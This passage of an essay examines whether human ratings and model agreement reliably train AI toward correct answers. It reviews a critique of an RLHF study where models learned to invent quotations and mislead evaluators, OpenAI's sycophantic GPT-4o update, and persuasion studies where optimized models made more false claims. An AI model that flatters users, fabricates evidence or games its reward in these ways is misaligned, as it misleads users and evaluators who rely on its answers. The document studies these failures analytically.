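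They traced this to two faults in the reading task. First, the code cut each story off at a limit of 482 tokens, so a model in training typically saw about a tenth of the passage. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. GPT-4o is a fallible judge, but when it had the full stories, it chose the right answer for 95% of the training examples and 92% of the validation examples.

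Second, the reward model never saw the story. It received only the question, the two answers and the trained model's argument, so it could not check whether a quotation supporting a wrong answer was invented. Chandna and colleagues think the best available policy was to guess an answer and cover the guess with a confident argument, and that the model learned to do this.

They also object that the original paper mentioned neither fault. One of its appendix tables does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, although that model saw the beginning of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

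The appendix experiment fits this diagnosis only in part. A model that answered the 12% or so of decidable questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 56%, against 50% for guessing throughout, so a small gain was possible even with shortened stories. Larger gains were possible if a fragment made one answer more likely without proving it. In the run that rewarded true correctness, the model did learn to be more accurate. Shortening the stories therefore probably doesn't explain the whole failure, and the uninformed reward model must also have contributed.

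### What the repair changed

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the trained model and the reward model. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because the original could not read such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering rather than after. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's instructions to have it determine whether the answer was correct, and to describe a system that checks each quotation against the story and marks it as verified or unverified.

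After these changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward model's approval now rose along with accuracy. A training curve in the replication's appendix instead shows accuracy rising from 36% to 70%. The different starting point hardly matters, because guessing gives 50% and the useful gain is the rise from there to about 70%.

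They also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the run did not meet their definition of reward hacking. This complicates their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to those two faults, because the newer model or the new prompts were enough to prevent it even with both faults present. The comparison does support the narrower claim that the model learned to answer correctly only when the story was available.

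The critique has other limits, most of which it states. It repaired one of the three settings and did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although that model had never seen the story either. It included no new human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the repaired model's wrong answers easier to spot. It also did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

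They found milder faults in the programming experiment. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain that model, and in the forum version they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect. The programming result thus holds up better than the reading results. Evaluators in the programming experiment could run the code, and their share of mistaken verdicts still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

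The critics think that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on their users' ratings. But they question whether the 2024 experiment measured how strong the incentive is when developers train on hired annotators' judgements in the standard way.

### The original researchers' reply

The forum version of the critique, posted on LessWrong as *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply by the original researchers. They say they left out the story deliberately, to imitate a situation in which people have too little time to check each answer against a long document. They defend shortening the stories by saying that popular training software commonly cuts inputs, and that leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this but many others may not.

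They also defend the word "unintended". The reward model was flawed by design, but nobody prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that a hackable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, since all human preference models are hackable to some degree. They accept that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

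The reply cites earlier research on debate as a precedent for withholding the story. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes that design on the same reading dataset. Both debaters read the story, but the judge sees only what they write. If one debater invents a quotation, the other can recognize it and gains by exposing it. The 2024 reward model received only one side's argument. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier work also had a tool that verified quotations. The precedent therefore supports withholding the story from a judge who has other ways to test claims, but the original researchers need a stronger point than that.

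Their point about time is stronger. At 250 words a minute, a typical story takes about 15 minutes to read, but evaluators had only three. They could search for lines that settled the question, but few could read the whole story. So although the evaluators had the story and the reward model did not, both judged mostly by the argument.

### How a judge with partial information shapes training

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically. In the standard model of human feedback, an evaluator compares two things a system did, s and s′, and prefers s with probability

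P(s preferred to s′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(s) − G(s′))))

Here G is the true value of each option and β measures how reliably the evaluator chooses the better one. If evaluators see everything that happened, then with unlimited comparisons their choices determine G up to an added constant, even if those choices are noisy. That is enough to determine the best behaviour.

Evaluators who see only part of what happened have to guess at the rest, so they compare behaviours by the value they would expect on average, given what they see and believe. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluators see, standard training rewards the system for how good its behaviour looks.

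On a reading question, a correct answer might be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model defends the right answer clumsily, an evaluator who hasn't read the story may be only 50% confident in it. If the model defends the wrong answer with an invented quotation, that confidence may rise to 80%. With β at 5, this evaluator prefers the wrong answer about 82% of the time, while an evaluator who knew the story would prefer the right one more than 99% of the time. More comparisons from the first evaluator would only train the reward model more precisely to favor invented quotations.

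Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such training goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system increases the amount by which evaluators overrate it, as when an assistant that installs software hides the error messages from a failed installation. In overjustification, the system accepts a worse result to make a better impression, as when it clutters its output with long logs to show it did its job. They prove that, under the same assumption, a system trained in this way is either as good as the truly best one or shows at least one of these failures. A philosophical system could inflate by omitting the objection that defeats its argument, and overjustify by adding pages of defensive qualifications to a sound two-line argument.

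They also show that if developers correctly model how evaluators form beliefs about what is hidden from them, the feedback sometimes still determines the true values. In other realistic cases, it leaves an ambiguity that no number of comparisons can remove. Another approach is to show evaluators more. *RLHS* (2025) proves that showing evaluators the later consequences of an answer brings their feedback close to that of an ideal judge, if they can look far enough ahead. This would help with advice on buying a car, since a buyer eventually learns whether the car was suitable.

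### Which parts of the condition anyone has tested

The reading experiments suggest a condition for trusting approval, which is that the judge must have the information needed to tell right from wrong. Together, the two groups tried three of the four combinations of informed and uninformed models and judges:

| What the trained model saw | What judged it in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened story | Reward model without the story | About 52% → about 50% |
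| Shortened story (presumably) | Answer key | Rose |
| Full story | Reward model with the story | 49% → 72% |
| Full story | Reward model without the story | Neither group ran this |

The last row matters most for advanced AI because it describes a capable system answering to a judge who knows less. The repair gave the story to both the model and the judge, so it cannot show how much the judge's information alone contributed. A model that knows the right answer might defend it because true claims are easier to support with good arguments. It might equally find that an invented quotation works just as well on a judge who can't check. Under Lang and colleagues' theory, training would favour whichever looked better to the judge.

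The repaired run also stopped at a moderate amount of training. Its 72% is weak evidence of what would happen under stronger optimization. In other studies, reward models tracked quality at first but later stopped doing so.

Information may not be enough either. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) describes a language model that decided whether a company should pursue a sales lead, using records that included the sales representative's own optimistic remarks. Giving the model the company's records lowered its strict accuracy from 41 to 18. Its recall (the share of correct items that it found) rose, but its precision (the share of its findings that were correct) fell sharply. Of the 35 genuine failures, 32 involved such remarks. This is a single company preprint about a narrow task, so it deserves limited weight. But the pattern is plausible, since a judge can have the evidence and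 still rely too heavily on a party with a reason to be optimistic.

Developers can also penalize misleading tactics directly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a small model played a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge to convict. Ordinary reinforcement learning often increased fabrication and misrepresentation. Adding penalties for such tactics made the model use many of them much less, and it could still move the judge towards conviction. But training can penalize a fabrication only if someone or something recognizes it, so this method also depends on what the judge knows.

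### A judge of philosophy: the faulty setup or the repaired one?

On one view, a judge of philosophy has the access to evidence that the original reward model lacked. That model failed because the evidence was in a story it could not see. A philosophical argument usually contains its own evidence, since a reader can see the premises and steps and test them against imagined cases. A reader can see what is wrong with the argument about Aunt Dahlia, for example, without any other document. Where an argument does rest on outside facts, such as what Kant wrote or what an experiment on consciousness found, a developer can supply the texts and have software check the quotations. A developer could also give evaluators the published objections to a position, just as the critics gave their reward model the story. Cooper and colleagues' raters, who had time and the whole critique, settled nearly all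 of their large disagreements.

The opposite view starts from the fact that the story settled the questions, and several people reading without time limits had confirmed the answers. No text settles whether a person survives the gradual replacement of their brain. Evaluators can read every published argument and still not know which premise to accept. Nobody has the information they would need, so nobody can fix the setup by providing it. Showing evaluators the consequences doesn't help much either, because a wrong view about personal identity may not produce any event that reveals the error.

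A judge of philosophy also depends on the system for much of what they see. Wen and colleagues found that trained models cherry-picked fragments of the passage to support wrong answers, and evaluators had trouble with this even when they could look up the fragments. A philosophical system can similarly describe a case that favours its view in detail and leave out a case that counts against it, while saying only true things. A reader who doesn't already know the missing case has no quotation to look up.

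An advocate of the first view would answer that this is a fault in the procedure, which developers can fix with an opposing system, as in debate. That seems right when an opponent could find the missing consideration. Debate helps less when both systems and all the evaluators take the same premise for granted.

How far apart the two views are depends on what correctness means. If the right answer is what people would endorse on reflection, a quick rating is like judging a story from its first page, and evaluators could get the missing information by reflecting further. But if the right answer is a fact that reflection may not reveal, even the best evaluators may lack the information they need, like the reward model without the story.

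Evaluators can have everything they need to judge whether an argument's conclusion follows, whether it describes an opponent's view fairly and whether it answers the standard objections. They often lack what they need to judge whether the same argument's starting premise is true. If a developer asks them only whether an answer is good, the single score mixes these judgements, and training will raise it by whichever route is easiest. Asking for separate verdicts, as Cooper and colleagues did with their seven scales, would let the developer train on the first three and leave judgements about premises out of the reward. The system would then get no credit for making a doubtful premise attractive, but it would also get no training in choosing premises well.

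## Training on user ratings: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The evaluators in the reading and programming experiments earned more money when their verdicts were correct. People who use a commercial chatbot have no such incentive. They ask about their own plans, beliefs and quarrels, and can click a thumbs-up button when they like an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI added these clicks to the reward signals for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

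### The added reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, explains how the company updates the model. Developers fine-tune it on good answers from people or other models, then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The weight developers give each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

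The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory of each user and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

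Changes that are harmless separately can together make a model flatter people. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user clicks score the flattering one 0.3 higher. The flattering answer gets the higher total score once clicks and similar signals carry more than 40% of the weight. If two changes each move 25% of the weight to such signals, the model would pass a test after either change alone but would flatter people after both.

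OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributes the flattery to too much focus on "short-term feedback". Neither post gives the weights or any test scores, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much of the flattery came from user ratings.

### The tests and the testers

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

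The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If training teaches a model to get clicks by flattering users, a test that counts clicks will show an improvement.

User approval also helped decide which model OpenAI released. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers built many versions of the update and tested the best few on users. The most successful version, which staff called HH, gave answers that users preferred and made them more likely to return each day. Choosing a version this way is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that such testing implicitly optimizes models for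 keeping users, even if no developer intends it.

Expert testers try out each model by hand, separately from the training signal, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible if OpenAI counts only formal reports as flags. Either way, OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and it later described this as the wrong call.

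The testers' warning is a single case, and nobody has published how often testers object to models that turn out to be fine. Their judgement was also a form of endorsement, but they had spent a long time with the model and knew the standard it should meet, whereas a user who clicks a rating is reacting to one answer.

### Withdrawal and later changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

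After the public reaction, OpenAI withdrew the most sycophantic version, but the one it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, and act on testers' concerns even when A/B results looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

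The same August post says that OpenAI watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But users who tried HH were more likely to return daily, so in April this measure favored the wrong version. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a company memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Why people return to a flatterer

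*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or not to. Compared with people who talked to the other version, those who talked to the flattering one rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

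The experiment shows that approval, trust and the wish to return all rose when an answer reinforced people's existing view of themselves. It does not show that the flattered people were wrong, because nobody established who had been at fault in these conflicts. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. This test uses the votes of Reddit users as its standard, and the researchers acknowledge that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms.

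Someone who asks a chatbot to assess their own theory of consciousness is in a similar position, because they are rating a verdict on themselves. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a New York accountant he was living in a computer simulation. Philosophers seriously debate whether anyone could rule this out, but a chatbot's agreement is not evidence if it validates whatever its user is inclined to believe.

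### Ratings of moral advice

Raters with no personal stake should be less open to flattery, and several studies have asked such people to judge moral advice. In one by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other participants. Another 900 people then rated advice on 50 dilemmas by GPT-4o and by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that raters judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

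The researchers had no independent measure of who was right, so "morally correct" meant correct in the raters' opinion. If GPT-4o gave worse advice in more appealing words, the study would have produced the same result. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of the gap. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier study that compared GPT-4 with undergraduates, argues that style makes LLMs seem morally superior.

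*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) also compared GPT-4 with Appiah, and tried to remove differences of style by giving the model one of his replies to imitate. It used 20 dilemmas published after the model's release. Members of the public, business students and a panel of academics and clergy rated the two sources about equally useful. When people had to choose one piece of advice, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The public picked it 59.6% of the time and the experts 55.5%, though the expert sample was too small for its result to be statistically significant.

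Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to this kind of evidence in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. A rater who reads quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time, and Marcus sees no reason to trust the rater over Appiah. Some raters did read quickly. Meincke and colleagues discarded 46 of the business students' 309 responses for coming less than 20 seconds after the dilemma appeared. But they discarded none of the experts' responses, and the experts did not prefer Appiah's answers either.

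Ratings of advice can also depend on whether raters know who wrote it. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 46.3% of people preferred the human's advice when they did not know its source, and 53.2% preferred the same advice when they did. A developer who trained a model on these choices would be training it partly on raters' feelings about the source.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

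None of these moral-advice studies optimized a model against the ratings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came closer, and it also measured factual accuracy independently. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

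The researchers then trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. To measure accuracy, the researchers had a model with web access check 466,769 factual claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

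| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for GPT-4o of March 2025 |
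| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.8 | Rose |

In the second-to-last row, the persuasion figure for the prompt is relative to a basic instruction to be persuasive and is averaged over models, while the accuracy figure is relative to other prompts and comes from a single model. The last row covers only models that the researchers had trained further in the same way.

According to the paper's summary, the methods that raised persuasion systematically lowered accuracy. The table supports this for prompting and for training aimed at persuasion, but not for scale, since larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. The drop in accuracy from using the reward model was also small. But picking the best of 12 replies is mild optimization, and the drop might grow if the reward model were used to pick from thousands.

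The false claims were probably a by-product of the pressure to persuade, not what persuaded people. One model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The strongest predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims in a conversation. Training for persuasion therefore favours conversations with more claims, and under these conditions more of the claims were false. In philosophy, the same pressure might produce answers with many considerations, some of them bad, and no fact-checker could count the bad ones.

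The newer GPT-4o in the table dates from 27 March 2025, so it may be the version that OpenAI restored in April, or a closely related one. If so, OpenAI replaced a sycophantic model with one that was more persuasive and less accurate than the GPT-4o of the previous summer. The dates do not prove the connection, and the experiment cannot show which part of OpenAI's training caused these differences.

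*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and skilled people persuade. Elite debaters, all semifinalists or better in major international competitions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. After further coaching against the same AI, the debaters trailed by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

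People in these conversations largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. If people cannot detect false statements of fact during a conversation, there is little reason to expect them to withhold immediate approval from an argument with a false premise about free will.

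### Immediate and considered endorsement

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of these people their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A developer who trained on opinions right after a conversation would mostly reward changes that do not last.

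People's opinions months later are not necessarily better. They may have forgotten good arguments along with bad ones, and they can drift back to an earlier view without thinking. Considered endorsement would mean still accepting an answer after hearing the strongest objections, checking the facts and taking time to think. The follow-up required none of this, and neither does a count of daily visits. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction avoids the haste of thumbs-up ratings, but a person can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that agrees with them.

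The long discussions among Cooper and colleagues' raters came closer to considered endorsement, but collecting such judgements at scale would be expensive. If 20 people each spent ten hours on every one of 1,000 questions, the total would be 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person.

### The case for endorsement as the target

Someone who thinks philosophical correctness is what people would accept on reflection can grant all of this and still defend endorsement as the standard. On this view, human judgement is the right thing to measure, but clicks and quick ratings are poor samples of it. A user who learned that the chatbot praised every business plan would probably take back the thumbs-up, and reflection differs from reaction in this willingness to take back a verdict for good reasons. The remedy would then be a better sample of human judgement.

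*Discerning What Matters* (2025) gives an analogy that seems to count against this view. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, without being competent at mathematics. The defender can reply that people give up this belief as soon as they divide by a half. A system that predicted their corrected answers would get the mathematics right, at least where correction is possible. The analogy therefore counts against predicting immediate answers, which both readings of correctness already rule out.

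It does raise a further problem about competence, because a system could predict the reflective verdict on euthanasia without being able to give the reasons for it. People reflect by examining reasons, so they could check the prediction only by doing the reflection themselves. A defender of endorsement therefore still needs systems to produce arguments that people can follow.

Disagreement between people is harder to handle. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one professional ethicist. The ethicist judged cases by scoring four duties, such as respect for a patient's autonomy, and the program inferred a rule that explained the judgements. It needed a definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it could approximate its trainer's judgement. If people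 still disagree after reflection, a developer has to decide whose verdicts to train on. One option is to reward a system for accurately reporting how reflective people divide on a question and why. This avoids choosing between them, but it doesn't tell a doctor what to do.

Developers would also have to keep a reflecting panel away from the system under test. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. The researchers had assigned the positions in advance, so the AI's success was not evidence that the positions were right. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so it may already be hard to find people who have not discussed a popular question with it.

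## Agreement between models as evidence and as a training signal

People who have all discussed a question with the same chatbot no longer judge that question independently, and models trained on much of the same text may not either. Agreement between models is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes, and developers can measure how often that happens only on questions with known answers.

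### Two models and a yes/no question

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of the questions and both are wrong on 9%. They therefore agree on 58% of the questions, and when they agree, they are right about 84% of the time (49/58).

Now suppose that B is wrong on 60% of the questions that A gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 18% of all questions and both right on 58%, so an agreed answer is right about 76% of the time. If the developer trains the two models until they always agree, and each is still right 70% of the time, an agreed answer is also right 70% of the time, so asking both models is no better than asking one.

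| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Models agree | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 9% | 58% | 84% |
| B wrong on 60% of A's errors | 58% | 18% | 76% | 76% |
| Trained to agree every time | 70% | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The models agree more often in each successive row, but an answer they agree on deserves less trust. A developer without an answer key can see only how often the models agree, so the change would look like progress. In Goldman's calculation, B's agreement multiplies the odds that A's answer is correct by 2.3 in the first row, 1.4 in the second and 1 in the third.

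Training models to agree could also change how accurate they are. B would improve if it learned to copy A on the questions where A was right, but both would get worse if they settled on the more popular mistake. Either way, a second opinion would no longer give the developer extra information.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks.

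This 60% is a different quantity from the 60% in the example, which is how often B errs when A does. Both rates affect how often an agreed answer is right on a question with four options. If two models are each right 70% of the time, err independently and choose wrong options at random, their agreed answer is right 94% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 18% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, their agreed answer is right 84% of the time. Many philosophical disputes are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a perfect copy of a person is the same person, and two models that are both wrong on such a question always agree.

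Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models with the same underlying design. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If a developer picks only the most accurate models for a panel, the models' errors will therefore tend to be less independent.

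Part of this pattern may come from the questions. Strong models fail mostly on hard questions, which often have one especially tempting wrong option that two unrelated people might also choose. Occasionally the answer key is wrong, and the models marked wrong for the same answer are right.

Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, and this judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. Training a strong model with such a judge as the reward would push it to give up correct answers that the judge had missed.

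*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) made a fairer but much smaller comparison that accounted for how often each model chose each wrong option. On 46 graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same 15 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 67%, against 31% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

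Most of Ding's audit concerns how often one model repeats its own answer, a signal that is easier to collect. The 53 graduate students involved drew 50 answers to each of their questions from three sizes of GPT-4.1, for a total of 265,000 answers. In every comparison, a model was more likely to be right when it repeated itself more, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On 77% of the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. It was also slightly less accurate than the mid-sized model, which repeated itself less. Some of this consistency came from the layout of the questions, since the models avoided option D wherever it appeared and whatever it contained.

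Repetition could still save money. Ding calculated that a system that stopped sampling once its answers agreed would need 60% fewer samples and make no more errors.

Developers can't assume that models from different companies are independent. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to infer independence from what models write. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file compressor. Two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common. After subtracting the effect of which characters each model tends to use, they tested whether models with fewer patterns in common also gave fewer of the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks.

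More dissimilar pairs of models shared fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four, and even the most dissimilar fifth of pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. A developer could apply the measure to philosophical essays because it needs no answer key, but the evidence that it predicts shared errors comes entirely from questions with known answers.

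### Fifteen models on Colombian law

If 15 models each answered 70% of yes/no questions correctly and erred independently, a majority of them would be right about 95% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-model majority vote on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Individual models' accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, and the majority vote scored 0.843, below the best single model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, it overstates how closely the models' errors match.

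Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but this depends on the comparison. The vote beat the 15 models' average accuracy of about 0.75 by almost ten points, and only four models beat the vote. The vote gave the weakest models as much weight as the strongest. An answer key showed which model was best at Colombian law, but nobody has such a key for open questions in ethics, so a vote may still be wiser there than relying on one model chosen without knowing which is best.

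They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer even though no vote can recover it. Fifteen random guesses would include the right option on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the figure is no evidence that the group knew the answers.

Some of the shared errors arose because the models preferred concrete options, so they tended to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above". The same habit could affect philosophical answers, since the best reply to a philosophical question is sometimes that its options rest on a confusion. None of the 15 models gave the expected answer to a question about when criminal law begins to protect life, which Manrique and colleagues attributed to contested legal doctrine. When doctrine is contested, either the models or the answer key could be wrong.

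### Rewarding the majority answer

Unlike these studies, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used agreement among a single model's responses as the training reward. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model trains on a test's questions without seeing the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

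Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model built for mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. The trained model also outperformed the original model's majority vote, so it did more than copy that vote. Its own votes improved as it improved during training. On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions that Ding used, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

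Zuo and colleagues explain why the method works even when the majority is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Wrong answers to these problems are spread over many different numbers, so even when the majority answer is wrong, most wrong responses differ from it and correctly receive a reward of 0.

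This protection disappears on a yes/no question. If the majority answer is wrong, every reward on that question is wrong, because the responses that match the majority earn a 1 and the others, which are all correct, earn a 0. A developer who trained a model this way on whether a person survives the gradual replacement of their brain would be relying entirely on the majority being right.

Zuo and colleagues say the method may fail when the training settings are unsuitable or the model lacks prior knowledge of the subject. When they trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

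Later work supports the average result. *CoRE* (2026) reports that majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. It describes the main danger as concentrated error, where a systematic mistake becomes the most common answer while correct reasoning remains in the minority.

### When the majority is wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority vote can pick the wrong answer. The sample may be too small to show which answer the model is most likely to give, or that answer may be wrong. A larger sample fixes only the first problem.

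Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes/no question in 60% of its responses. The majority answer among 11 responses is then right about 75% of the time, and among 101 responses about 98%. If the model gives the right answer in only 40% of its responses, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%, so more voting makes the wrong answer nearly certain. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer generally cannot tell from the votes alone which case applies.

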